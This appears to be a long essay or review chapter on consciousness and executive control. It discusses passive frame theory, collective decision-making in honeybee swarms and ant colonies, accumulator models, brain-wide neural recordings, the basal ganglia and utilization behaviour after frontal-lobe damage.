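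Demis Basso offered a counterexample. He drew a figure that looks like five unconnected line segments until the viewer turns her head sideways and sees the letters E and F. After that, he says, she can no longer see only segments. Something she has learned seems to change what she experiences. Morsella and colleagues can accept the example, because they allow knowledge to influence a content while unconscious processes are still forming it. This answer is consistent, but it could accommodate almost any case in which one experience seems to alter another, so it is hard to think of an observation that would count against strong encapsulation.

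### The reflexive imagery task

Morsella's group also tested how contents enter consciousness. In the reflexive imagery task, which Allen and colleagues introduced in 2013, participants look at a drawing of a familiar object, such as a cat, for a few seconds. The experimenter tells them not to say the object's name silently to themselves, and to press a button if they do. In the first study, the name came to mind anyway on about 86 per cent of trials.

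Later versions used more complicated mental operations. Participants counted objects when they were trying not to, and some even turned words into Pig Latin, the children's game in which "car" becomes "ar-cay". Morsella and colleagues conclude that sophisticated thoughts enter consciousness in much the same reflex-like way as smells or nausea.

One weakness of the method is that only the participant can tell whether the name came to mind, so the experimenter can't check the button presses. The instruction may also cause part of the effect. In the 1980s Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear and found that they kept thinking of one. The instruction in the imagery task doesn't mention a cat, but it does draw attention to naming. Bhangal and colleagues reported in 2016 that the name comes to mind less often once the same picture has appeared many times. This supports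 the comparison with reflexes, which also weaken with repetition, although boredom might have a similar effect.

People don't ordinarily translate words into Pig Latin when they see them, so the Pig Latin experiment must have prepared the participants to do it. This preparation then shaped what came to mind, against their wishes, which suggests a goal-holder working outside consciousness with the wrong goal. The task doesn't show how people select actions, though, because a participant who can't help thinking "cat" can still keep from saying it.

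### Many limited motor systems

In passive frame theory, each motor system has access to the whole conscious field but responds to only some of its contents. Morsella and colleagues give the example of a guest at Thanksgiving dinner who thinks of a famous saying and is about to say it. Then the smell of hot chocolate prompts a plan to drink, and since nobody can drink and speak at once, the saying goes unspoken. The same words in the guest's head now produce a different response. They call this comparison of one plan with the rest of the field a frame check. It has to happen very fast, because new information can alter even the quickest voluntary movements, such as a glance.

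Dennett's "Cartesian Theatre" is the mistaken idea that experience appears on an inner stage before an inner spectator. Passive frame theory looks uncomfortably similar, as its proponents concede. They reply that the audience consists of many small motor systems, none of which can do what the whole does. For example, the system that shapes the lips for a word doesn't understand what is being said or the situation in which it is said.

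This is Dennett's method of replacing one intelligent part with a team of stupid ones, and it stops the homunculus regress for each motor system. But when the plan to speak and the plan to drink are both active, something has to determine which one is carried out. Morsella and colleagues agree that an unconscious mechanism must give one plan more influence over behaviour than its rivals. If that mechanism is a single place where plans compete, it is a selector, so the theory may still need a central controller of the weakest kind, even though it does without an inner agent.

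Passive frame theory also differs from global workspace theory, the best-known theory in which consciousness brings information together. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed, the brain broadcasts conscious information to many specialised processes, including those that interpret, learn and make decisions. In passive frame theory, the information goes only to the systems for action. The conscious field itself does not process the information, because it has no memory and does no reasoning.

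### Allowing a conflict without settling it

Morsella and colleagues argue that consciousness allows competing urges to conflict and makes a resolution possible, but does not decide the outcome. They compare it to the internet, which lets people in different cities argue but can't settle their argument, and to an interpreter who helps two parties negotiate without deciding anything for them. Unconscious processes resolve the conflict, and the result depends on the particular systems involved, including how strong each one is.

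Comparing consciousness to the internet or an interpreter raises some problems for the theory. Liad Mudrik asks where the integration happens. If two people reach agreement online, they do the integrating and the internet only carries their messages. By the same reasoning, unconscious systems integrate the urge to breathe with the urge not to, so it is misleading to call integration the function of consciousness. She suggests saying that consciousness enables unconscious integration. This seems right, and it would change little in the theory besides the wording. Basso objects that real interpreters affect negotiations by their tone and choice of words. If conscious experience were like that, it would shape the outcome and would not be entirely passive.

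Richard Lathe prefers to compare consciousness to a courtroom where the evidence comes together, while the judge and jury reach their verdict in private. His version makes the gap in the theory easier to see, because a theory of purposive behaviour has to explain the judge and jury.

Passive frame theory can explain how the warmth and the smoke both come to affect the legs of the creature in the cave, but it can't predict that the creature will leave. With thinner smoke and snow outside, the creature might well have stayed, and the theory doesn't specify at what point it would leave instead. Morsella and colleagues suggest that the strongest plan may simply be the one carried out, and they doubt that general principles will predict how conflicts between different systems turn out. Other researchers have built detailed models of how competition between actions is resolved. Passive frame theory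 could adopt one of them, but the explanation of the choice would then come from that model.

Passive frame theory improves on a set of separate feedback loops. Feedback alone could not easily explain how remembering the milk turns someone towards the shop. In the theory, the thought of milk and the sight of the turning to the shop are contents of the same conscious field, so both can influence the next step. But the theory doesn't explain why the thought came at that corner, or why it outweighed the wish to get home. And since the field has no memory, some unconscious system has to store the goal if the person stops to talk to a neighbour before reaching the shop.

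Mudrik also asks what role intention has in the theory. She imagines a human in the cave, deliberating about whether to run and leave his belongings behind. If unconscious systems determine what he does, his conscious deliberation may be an illusion. Morsella and colleagues reply that consciousness does not reason. Systems devoted to reasoning put their conclusions into the field, where they influence action like any other content. So the man's thought "I'll leave the books" has an effect, because it changes how his motor systems respond to the sight of the door. But his determination to leave would have to consist in the strength of an unconscious plan. The theory thus splits an intention into a conscious part that the man can report and an unconscious part that keeps him committed to it.

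In their reply, Morsella and colleagues also make the surprisingly strong claim that the same conscious contents will always yield the same voluntary action. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the outcome of a conflict depends on the strengths of unconscious systems. Suppose months of training have strengthened a diver's plan to hold her breath. She might now stay under in a situation where she would once have surfaced, even if the two moments felt exactly alike. The theory could avoid this only if every difference in strength showed up in experience, for example as a weaker urge to breathe. Anil Seth cites evidence against that from Parkinson and Haggard, who found that stimuli people could not report seeing influenced their voluntary decisions to hold back an action.

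### Could the unconscious systems manage alone?

The theory's boldest claim is that competing plans for the skeletal muscles can't be integrated unconsciously. Alisabeth Ayars points out that a single counterexample would refute it, and she thinks there may be one. In some experiments, a pair of arrowheads flashes up too briefly for participants to notice. After a delay, visible arrowheads tell them which button to press. Participants respond more slowly when the two pairs point the same way. The usual explanation is that the hidden arrowheads started a response and an unconscious mechanism then suppressed it. Ayars adds that seeing an object prepares the hand to grasp it, yet people in a shop don't feel a constant urge to grab things. Presumably something suppresses these plans before anyone feels them. Morsella and colleagues could say that suppressing a plan differs from integrating two,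 but their favourite example, holding one's breath, also involves suppressing a reflex.

Infants raise a similar problem. A newborn sucks when a nipple touches the back of its palate, but it sucks in shorter bursts if the liquid is salty. Hana D'Souza and Andrew Bremner infer that newborns are conscious by the theory's standards. They may well be, but a simple circuit could also shorten a burst of sucking when a taste receptor fires, and the theory gives no clear way to tell which conflicts are simple enough for a circuit.

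Driving is a less convincing counterexample. Moshe Gur describes coming out of a daydream after ten kilometres with no memory of the road, although the driver must have decided several times whether to change lanes. He concludes that the driver settled these conflicts without consciousness. But the driver may have been conscious of them and then forgotten. Morsella and colleagues note that when an action becomes practised, it is difficult to say what has dropped out of consciousness, because practice also changes what people pay attention to. They prefer to compare processes that are never conscious, such as the response of the pupil to light, with ones that almost always are, such as the hunger for air while holding one's breath.

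Some of the evidence about hidden stimuli may be unreliable. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* argues that reports of high-level cognition without awareness largely reflect poor measurement. Researchers often asked participants to say yes or no to whether they had seen something, then analysed only the "no" trials. Single answers are partly a matter of chance, so these trials can include some in which the participant did see something. When researchers use graded scales, even subtle effects tend to appear only when participants have at least a faint impression of the stimulus. If this is right, it weakens the objections from Ayars and Seth. It also weakens some of the theory's own support, because Morsella and colleagues cite experiments in which invisible stimuli led participants to press the correct one of two buttons.

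However, it does not refute the idea that unconscious processes select the action. Being unaware of a stimulus is different from being unaware of how one responds to it. Someone can see the carrot and the crisps clearly, and find her hand going to the crisps, without experiencing the race between the two responses.

People usually respond within about 450 milliseconds in laboratory tasks where two responses conflict, and estimates suggest that consciousness takes hundreds of milliseconds to emerge. Bernhard Hommel and Reinout Wiers therefore doubt that it could help with the conflict in progress, and suggest that it helps with the next one. A smoker who is conscious of her craving can tell her friends that she wants to quit and plan to go running when she feels stressed. They compare conscious will to sailing, where the sailor reaches the destination by adjusting to the wind, rather than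 to steering a motorboat. Morsella and colleagues reply that consciousness must work at the pace of ordinary voluntary action, which varies with the action. That is reasonable for holding one's breath, which may last a minute, but much less convincing for pressing a button. The smoker's case is also hard for Morsella and colleagues to explain, because her craving seems to lead to a thought and the thought to a plan, which strong encapsulation allows only indirectly.

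Susan Blackmore objects that the article assumes from its first sentence that consciousness has a function. In her view, perception, memory and learning evolved because they were useful, and consciousness need not be something extra with a use of its own. She also denies that looking at a brain reveals any difference between conscious and unconscious processes. Morsella and colleagues think it is too early to conclude that consciousness does nothing. They add that we can often imagine the body working without a part it in fact uses, since evolution did not arrive at every possible solution.

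They also compare consciousness with amylase, the enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. A biologist can say what amylase is for without knowing how it works, so their question is sensible. But their evidence lacks the kind of controlled test a chemist can run by adding amylase to one dish of starch and not another, because nobody can remove a swimmer's consciousness and leave the rest of her brain working as before. People acting during a seizure behave as if they were ignoring important information, but the seizure has disturbed much more than their awareness. The case that consciousness is "essential" therefore rests on correlations and is weaker than the case that it is "passive".

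### Attention without an inner watcher

Even if consciousness is passive, something might select what enters it, and Paul Dux argues that attention does. When two targets appear in a rapid stream of images, people often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. Dux takes this and related findings to show that visual awareness depends on attention directed by the viewer's goals. If so, consciousness is less passive than the theory describes. Morsella and colleagues reply that researchers define attention in many ways, and that anyone who holds this view would have to explain why noticing nausea or a gas leak requires attention.

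Nearly a decade later, Morsella, Brauer and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject in *Attention, the homunculus, and the Greek theater effect*, where they support the idea that attention is an effect and not a cause. On this view, some signals have a higher priority than others, a person's current task prepares her to respond to certain things, and "attention" is a name for the result. No inner watcher directs it. They find support in dreams, in blind patches of the visual field and in anosognosia, a condition in which patients are unaware of their own disability. The earlier reply suggests why such conditions matter. Someone who lost half of her conscious field would not notice the loss unless some system produced a content about it, whereas an inner watcher presumably would notice.

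The 2025 commentary offers a good argument against an inner agent that directs attention, but not against control, since it keeps most of the mechanisms for directing attention. The state of being prepared for a task holds a goal, because it favours whatever is relevant to the task. Ranking signals by priority also requires something to set the priorities.

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, gives awareness a more active role in his attention schema theory. The brain keeps a rough model of the body, which helps it control the arms and legs. Graziano proposes that it also keeps a rough model of its own attention, which helps it control that attention. This model leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals, and represents attention as a kind of inner grasp of things. According to the theory, people who say they are aware of an apple are reporting what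 this model contains. The theory aims to explain why people believe in an inner watcher even though there isn't one.

In passive frame theory, experience informs the muscles, whereas in Graziano's theory awareness belongs to a system that controls attention. Wolfgang Prinz objects that passive frame theory links consciousness to action without explaining why the job requires experience and not some other kind of signal. He thinks an explanation should identify features that the experience and the job have in common, and he mentions Graziano's theory and his own as attempts to do so. Graziano's theory does offer such features, because a simplified model of attention would describe something much like what people say awareness is. Neither theory explains how a person comes to prefer one goal to another, though. A model of attention could help someone keep her mind on buying the milk just as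 well as on getting home.

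## The case for control spread across many parts

In passive frame theory, unconscious systems settle the conflict between the creature's urge to flee the smoke and its urge to stay warm, but the theory doesn't explain how. The competing plans may act on one another until one prevails, with no single part of the brain choosing between them, much as several hundred honeybees that have found a dozen hollow trees can end up committed to one.

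Psychologists use the term executive control for the mental processes that regulate other mental processes and behaviour. People exercise it when they resist a habit or switch between tasks. According to Badre, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, one of the oldest questions in the field is whether the brain has one executive controller, many or none. Researchers still disagree, and most of them look for controllers in particular regions. Zhou, Ochsner and Bassett (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, observe that cultural ideas about power and morality are linked to how scientists define control. People who have spent their lives in schools and firms, where somebody is in charge, may expect the brain to have a controller too.

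Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017), in *Control without Controllers*, argue that the brain may have no central controller. They accept that controlling a process differs from carrying it out, but deny that the brain needs separate parts for the two. In a distributed system, the same units do the basic work and regulate it, and control emerges from simple rules about how the units affect each other. Such systems are hard to picture, so the paper describes several that biologists understand well, mainly insect colonies and other animal groups. It then re-examines research on executive control for signs that the brain works in a similar way.

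Ant colonies show something like self-control. National Geographic's *How The “Anternet” Succeeds by Showing Restraint* describes red harvester ants, which gather seeds in dry country, where a forager risks dying of dehydration. Some colonies forage in any weather, while others hold back on dry days. Deborah Gordon, the Stanford biologist who studies them, has found that no ant makes this decision for the colony. An ant waiting in the nest is more likely to go out if she often touches antennae with foragers bringing seeds back, so fewer ants leave when fewer return.

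An ant colony can show restraint although no ant in it does, so a person's restraint isn't enough evidence that the brain has an executive. The comparison can't prove that brains have no executive.

### How a swarm chooses a home

The best-studied case is harder to explain than foraging because it involves a choice. In spring a honeybee colony divides, and the old queen leaves with thousands of workers. They hang in a cluster near the old hive for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, search for a cavity to live in. The scouts may find many, but the swarm has to move to one place because it has only one queen, who takes no part in choosing it.

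A scout that has found a cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, from which other scouts can learn the site's direction and distance. She dances longer for a better site. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Secret Life of Bees*, a scout may make 200 or more circuits for an ideal cavity and far fewer for a mediocre one. Scouts that follow the dance inspect the site and may then dance for it themselves, so a good site gains supporters faster than a poor one. Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, once offered swarms five boxes, four mediocre and one excellent. They chose the excellent box in 80 per cent of the trials.

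Recruitment alone works less well when two sites are about equally good, because both can keep gaining scouts. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, found that scouts also discourage each other. A scout butts her head against a dancer and buzzes for about a fifth of a second. Biologists already knew this stop signal from bees returning from dangerous flowers. In close-up recordings of 40 dancing scouts, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals. On average, these bees stopped dancing 36 seconds after their first signal.

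One stop signal rarely ends a dance, but the effect of repeated signals builds up. In another 109 dances, most of the 525 stop signals came near the end. This might only mean that signals and endings both become more likely as a dance goes on. Seeley and colleagues reply that long dances would then have received many signals by their middle, but they did not. This argument is fairly good, although a stronger test would deliver artificial signals to some dancers and not to others.

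To find out which scouts stop which dancers, researchers took two swarms, one after the other, to an island with no natural nesting cavities and put out two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While each swarm was choosing, they tracked dancers with a microphone and noted which bee gave each stop signal. Dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. A few persistent bees could have produced this difference, so the researchers also counted individuals. At least 46 bees had signalled to dancers of the other colour and at least 14 to dancers of their own, still far from the split expected from the numbers of marked scouts.

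The scouts complete the choice at the boxes rather than on the cluster. When enough scouts are present at one box, a number biologists call the quorum, some of them return and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. After the piping began, the pattern of stop signals changed. Dancers received 185 signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts of each colour. The signals had become a general call to stop dancing, which helps ensure that all the scouts are on the cluster when the swarm leaves.

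Two further swarms had only one box. During the choice, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. After the piping, the figures were 86 per cent with one box and 77 per cent with two. These results fit the idea that the early signals mainly suppress a rival site. Four swarms is a small sample, but the two kinds of trial support each other.

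### The arithmetic of a deadlock

Seeley and colleagues also modelled other rules. If scouts converted rivals directly to their own site, or gave stop signals to every dancer they met, two equal sites would hold equal numbers of scouts indefinitely. The deadlock breaks only if scouts mainly target dancers for the other site and signal often enough.

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, worked out how often is enough. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two sites, and U the share committed to neither. If both sites have the value v, then A changes at the rate

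A′ = vU + vAU − A/v − sAB.

The first term stands for uncommitted scouts that find the site on their own, and the second for those that dancers recruit. The third stands for scouts that lose interest, which happens more slowly if the site is good. The last stands for scouts that rivals silence with stop signals of strength s. The equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged. *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* uses the same four processes to design groups of artificial agents.

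Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens to a small lead:

(A − B)′ = (A − B)(vU − 1/v).

The stop signals have dropped out because the two camps silence equal numbers of each other's bees. But the silenced bees become uncommitted, which raises U, and the lead grows only if U is greater than 1/v². That threshold is a ninth of the scouts when v = 3 and one in 25 when v = 5. It falls because a scout committed to a better site recruits faster and stays committed longer, so she needs fewer uncommitted bees around her to replace herself.

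At the tipping point, U equals 1/v². Recruitment then exactly makes up for lost interest, and the stop signals only have to offset new discoveries, which add v × 1/v², or 1/v, to each camp. Each camp holds half of the remaining scouts, (v² − 1)/(2v²). Setting s times the square of that share equal to 1/v gives

s = 4v³ / (v² − 1)².

The deadlock between two sites of value 3 breaks when s exceeds about 1.69, and between two sites of value 5 when s exceeds about 0.87. Better sites need less inhibition because a lead can grow while few scouts are uncommitted, and those few scouts make few of the new discoveries that keep the two camps equal in size.

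Suppose a swarm's stop signals have a strength of 1.2. The swarm will then wait when two equal sites are mediocre but pick one at random when both are good. If both sites have a value of 3, it settles with about 45 per cent of the scouts committed to each and 9 per cent free. If both have a value of 5, it can't stay balanced, and whichever site gets slightly ahead by chance ends up with about 73 per cent of the scouts, while the other has about 23 per cent.

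Pais and colleagues point out that a swarm with two poor options does well to wait, because its uncommitted scouts may still find something better. In their simulations, the swarm then moves to the better site. But it can't wait forever, because the bees live on the honey they carried from the old hive. In simulation, the same swarm chooses one of its two mediocre sites if the strength of the stop signals slowly rises past 1.69. Strong stop signals also make the swarm treat sites of more unequal value as if they were equal, and it may then choose the worse one if that site gains an early lead.

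### Deciding without comparing

No bee has to compare two sites. A scout can inspect one cavity, dance for it and head-butt a few scouts dancing for another without learning what that other cavity is like. The swarm compares the sites through the rates at which the two camps gain and lose bees. If "deciding" means settling on one of several outcomes in a way that depends on their value, the swarm as a whole decides, rather than any single bee. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* goes further and treats the whole colony as the subject of a perception experiment, examining how its response changes with the quality of the sites.

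Deciding in this sense falls well short of deliberate action, in which an agent weighs alternatives by their expected outcomes. The parts still need considerable skill, since a scout has to judge whether a cavity would suit a colony. But the model explains a different skill, so the explanation avoids the homunculus regress. It also needs no selector, because scouts detect a quorum separately at each site and the options are never brought together in one place.

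A critic could reply that the real controller is natural selection, which tuned the length of the dances, the strength of the stop signals and the size of the quorum. Pais and colleagues accept this in their model, where evolution could set the stop-signal strength that makes a swarm hold out for better sites. Harvester ants are a clearer example, since Gordon found that colonies that forage less on dry days tend to leave more daughter colonies. On this view, the swarm's goal of finding a good home comes from outside the swarm.

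This is true, but it doesn't mean the swarm has a central controller. Selection acted on earlier generations and has no influence on which box the scouts choose this afternoon. Much the same is true of the set point for body temperature. The objection does limit what the bees can show about people, though. Every scout inherits much the same standard for a good cavity, so the bees only have to agree on the best way to meet it. A swarm can't decide to prefer a small nest near the lake this year, whereas a person who remembers the milk has acquired a new goal that they didn't inherit. The bees therefore show that choice between means can be distributed, but not where a new goal comes from.

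### Accumulators that inhibit each other

Seeley and colleagues were looking for cross inhibition in swarms because neuroscientists had already put it into models of the brain. Marius Usher and James McClelland published a well-known one in 2001, the leaky competing accumulator. It is a race to a threshold like the one between carrot and crisps, except that each counter, or accumulator, also suppresses the others. With two of them, the first changes at the rate

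x₁′ = I₁ − kx₁ − bx₂ + noise,

where x₁ is its activity and I₁ the evidence coming in for its action. The leak k makes activity fade unless evidence renews it, and b is the strength of the inhibition from the other accumulator. The same equation holds for the second accumulator with the numbers exchanged. Activity can't fall below zero.

Leaving out the noise and subtracting again gives the growth of the lead d = x₁ − x₂:

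d′ = (I₁ − I₂) − (k − b)d.

Suppose the evidence favours the first action slightly, at 1.1 to 1.0. If leak and inhibition are equal, the lead grows by 0.1 per unit of time, so the system adds up the difference in the evidence without loss. If the leak is stronger than the inhibition by 0.5, the lead levels off at 0.2, which may be too small for a clear decision. If inhibition is stronger than the leak, the lead grows faster as it gets larger, until the weaker accumulator drops to zero. Decisions are then firm, but late evidence is unlikely to reverse them.

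Unlike this model, the swarm is sensitive to whether both options are good or both are bad, because each dancer's effect on recruitment depends on the quality of her site. In the equation for d, only the difference between the two inputs matters, so two excellent options produce the same contest as two poor ones. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* makes this criticism of the drift-diffusion model, a close relative that adds up the difference between two streams of evidence. For an animal choosing what to eat, it can matter a great deal whether both options are good or both are bad.

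Models with competing accumulators match how long people take to respond and how often they make mistakes, which shows that the brain behaves as if it contained such accumulators. Neuroscientists have to record from the brain to learn whether it does contain them and, if so, whether they are in one place.

### Two reaches at once

According to the affordance competition hypothesis of Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, the brain begins to prepare several movements as soon as it perceives opportunities for them. "Affordance" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for such an opportunity. Cisek thinks textbooks are wrong when they describe behaviour as a sequence in which the brain perceives the world, then decides what to do, then plans the movement. On his account, when someone at a desk has a cup on one side and a ringing phone on the other, the brain partly prepares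 both reaches, and the two compete in the same regions that will guide the arm. Information about what the person needs biases the competition while it runs.

Cisek and Kalaska (2005) tested this in monkeys. A red spot and a blue spot appeared on opposite sides of a screen and then vanished, and the monkey had to remember their positions. After a delay, a coloured cue showed which spot was the target, and a later signal told the monkey to move. The researchers recorded cells in the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare arm movements. Each cell there is most active before reaches in its preferred direction. During the delay, cells that preferred the red spot's position were active at the same time as those that preferred the blue spot's. After the colour cue appeared, activity for the chosen reach grew and activity for the other died away.

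If the brain chose first and planned afterwards, this region should have stayed inactive until the cue, so the experiment counts against the textbook order. However, it averaged recordings across many trials. A monkey that guessed "red" on half of the trials and "blue" on the rest would produce the same average as one that prepared both reaches every time. Dekleva, Kording and Miller recorded many premotor cells at once in a similar task in 2018, and on single trials the cells mostly reflected one plan. The plans may still compete, but perhaps the brain switches between them instead of holding both at once.

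The cue could settle the competition only because the monkey had learned that a red cue means reaching for the red spot, and the premotor cells for the two reaches don't contain that rule. Cisek accepts that biasing signals come from other areas, including the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. So the competition can be distributed while one of its inputs comes from something that more or less holds the goal.

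Evidence from insects points more directly towards distributed control, because researchers can map their whole nervous system. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of the spinal cord. The diagram shows many local loops, each linking the senses and muscles of one body part, with longer connections between the loops. Some biologists had assigned the fly's executive functions to two structures in the middle of its brain, the central complex and the mushroom body, but these appear to supervise the loops without every action passing through them. However, a wiring diagram can't show how much influence each connection has at a given moment, and animals vary. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* contrasts the hydra, whose diffuse net of nerves has no centre, with a flatworm whose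 brain sends commands down two nerve cords.

### Choice across the whole brain

Until recently, neuroscientists recorded from one or two regions at a time, usually where they expected to find decision-related activity, so they could not rule out such activity elsewhere. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, aimed to record from almost the whole mouse brain during a single task. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) describe the results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. They inserted fine probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, of which 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons.

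A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned water. The patch was sometimes faint and sometimes missing, but for long stretches it appeared on one side in 80 per cent of trials, so a mouse could use experience to guess. The mice were right 81 per cent of the time overall and nearly 59 per cent when no patch appeared, which is better than chance.

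Signals about the patch appeared briefly in the visual areas. Activity then built up gradually in several regions of the midbrain and hindbrain, and this activity also reflected which way the mouse would turn. An accumulator should produce this kind of gradual build-up, and some of the regions that showed it are far from the prefrontal cortex. Signals related to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

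Widespread brain activity during a choice does not show that the whole brain makes the choice. If a firm's director decided to close an office, a survey that afternoon would find that every employee knew about the decision, even though only the director made it. Similarly, one brain region might determine the choice and send copies of the result to the others, which need information about a movement to keep the body balanced or to interpret visual signals.

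To test whether a brain region causes a behaviour, researchers silence the region and see whether the behaviour changes. Meshulam and colleagues note that regions with decision signals can sometimes be silenced with little effect on behaviour. This supports the objection, because it shows that a region may carry a signal the choice doesn't depend on. But it is also a problem for the view that one of those regions is the controller. If an animal chooses equally well without that region, other regions must be able to make the choice, just as a swarm can still choose after losing a few scouts.

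Timing can help too, since a copied signal can't appear before the original. Most sessions in the mouse study used only two probes at once, so the map combines many animals and days. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two larger probes to record from 3,072 channels at once while mice made complicated sequences of licks. They could follow decision signals as they appeared across more than 20 regions. Even a clear order would leave some doubt, because a region that becomes active early may not influence the others.

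### A selector that understands nothing

The basal ganglia are the hardest case for the distributed view. In *The Basal Ganglia: A Vertebrate Solution to the Selection Problem?*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argue that vertebrates have a central device for choosing between actions. Many brain systems can produce behaviour, but they share one body. When a lamprey meets a possible mate while a predator is near, one part of its brain sends the basal ganglia a signal for mating and another part sends a signal for escape. The signals compete, and the strength of each represents how urgent the action is.

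The basal ganglia select an action by ceasing to hold it back. Their output cells are active nearly all the time, and this activity holds back the systems that produce movement. A strong signal for escape quiets the output cells that hold escape back, while the cells that hold mating back stay active, so the lamprey flees. Nothing in the circuit represents what a predator is or why fleeing would help.

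Redgrave and colleagues also argue that a central selector needs fewer connections. Competing systems could inhibit one another directly, as scout bees do, but each would then need a connection to every other. Ten systems would need 90 connections, and an eleventh would add 20 more. With a central selector, each system needs one connection to the selector and one back, so ten systems need 20 connections and an eleventh adds two. Bees don't need this wiring because they can walk about and meet each other, which neurons can't do.

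If this account is right, vertebrates have a central controller in the weakest sense, a selector. Because it only compares bids that come from elsewhere, it does not hold goals, let alone act as an inner agent. Its existence would refute the claim that vertebrate behaviour needs no central controller of any kind, but would not refute the claim that nothing in the system needs to understand the choice.

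The textbook *Philosophy of Neuroscience* counts the basal ganglia as part of a distributed system for much the same reason. It describes the nervous system as a heterarchy, in which several controllers act on the same thing and no higher controller unites them. The neocortex, for instance, can't reset the body's daily clock by command, so a person who wants to reset it has to go out into the daylight. The basal ganglia combine the evaluations of many controllers and send a result back to all of them, which the book compares to counting votes. If three voters each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 89.6 per cent of the time.

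That calculation assumes that the voters make their mistakes independently and are all answering the same question. Brain regions that rely on the same eyes will often be wrong together, and the antelope's thirst and its fear of the lion are not rival answers to one question. The comparison fits several regions detecting whether a shape in the grass is a lion much better than it fits a choice between drinking and staying safe. That choice requires bids on a common scale, which a selector can't provide. Learning from rewards may gradually adjust the strength of each bid, which would give the antelope a way to weigh thirst against danger that separate feedback loops lacked.

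Some evidence suggests that the basal ganglia don't even select actions. David Thura and Cisek reported in 2017 that while monkeys were weighing up two reaches, cells in the premotor and motor cortex began to favour one target before cells at the output of the basal ganglia did. The basal ganglia cells reflected how urgently the monkey needed to commit, and distinguished the targets only once the choice was nearly complete. On this view, the options compete in the cortex, and the basal ganglia control how quickly the competition is settled. But the monkeys were choosing between two similar reaches, and choosing between mating and escape may work differently.

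Whichever account is correct, a selector deals with the bids that are strong at that moment, so something has to keep the bid for milk strong while the shopper walks past a bakery. That function could be distributed. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) proposes a detailed model of memory and control in which each control state is a pattern of activity across a network and no single neuron stands for it. Such a pattern still holds a goal if it biases everything else. People with frontal-lobe damage can often state a goal yet fail to act on it, which suggests that this bias does not arise by itself.

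## The case for a central controller

A woman decides at breakfast to buy milk on her way home. Nothing in view reminds her of it, either during eight hours at work or at the corner near the shop, where she has walked straight on for years. Defenders of a central controller argue that if she turns anyway, something in her, which need not be an inner agent, must have held the goal all day and given the weaker action enough support to overcome her habit.

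### A supervisor for unfamiliar situations

In the 1980s the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed that people control their actions at two levels. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) describes the lower level as a set of schemata, learned routines such as reaching and grasping, which Shallice compared to computer programs. Sights and situations activate schemata, active schemata inhibit one another, and the strongest takes control. Norman and Shallice called this competition contention scheduling. It resembles the race between accumulators and needs no supervision, so a person can make her usual cup of tea while thinking about something else.

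The upper level is the supervisory attentional system. It matters when no schema is clearly the strongest, or when the strongest is wrong for the occasion. It affects action indirectly, by further activating some schemata and inhibiting others. Contention scheduling then selects an action as before.

The theory predicts that someone whose supervisory system fails will go on acting, but will do whatever their surroundings most strongly trigger. The French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who behaved much like this in 1983. He would show a patient an object, such as a glass, and then bring it within reach without giving any instruction. A healthy person would presumably ask what to do with it. Some patients with frontal-lobe damage took the object and used it, which Lhermitte called utilization behaviour. They noticed no mismatch between their actions and their intentions,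 and said they had wanted to do it.

Lhermitte and colleagues later examined 35 patients who used objects in this way, 40 who imitated the examiner without being asked, and, for comparison, 50 with other conditions. Of the 29 patients whose damage was confined to the frontal lobes, 96 per cent used objects in this way, imitated the examiner, or did both. They concluded that the parietal lobes, further back in the brain, drive such actions when the frontal lobes no longer inhibit them.

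For *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II*, Lhermitte observed two patients in everyday places, including a lecture room, a garden and an apartment. Iaccarino and colleagues recount that he only had to describe his home as a museum for the patients to begin examining the furniture and commenting on the pictures. Other doctors took a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes into a lecture room with a board and pens, and he soon started teaching them. Giving a lesson is organised behaviour with an aim, so these patients still had goals, but they took them from the room they were in.

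When a doctor holds out a glass, a patient might reasonably think he is meant to use it. To rule this out, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, gave a patient other tasks while irrelevant objects lay nearby. The patient, who had damage low on the inner side of both frontal lobes, still picked the objects up and used them. He did so mostly in the short gaps between tasks, and more often when the task involved listening and speaking than when it involved looking and moving. This fits contention scheduling well, because a task that occupies the hands supports a schema that competes with using the objects, and that competition is missing in the gaps between tasks.

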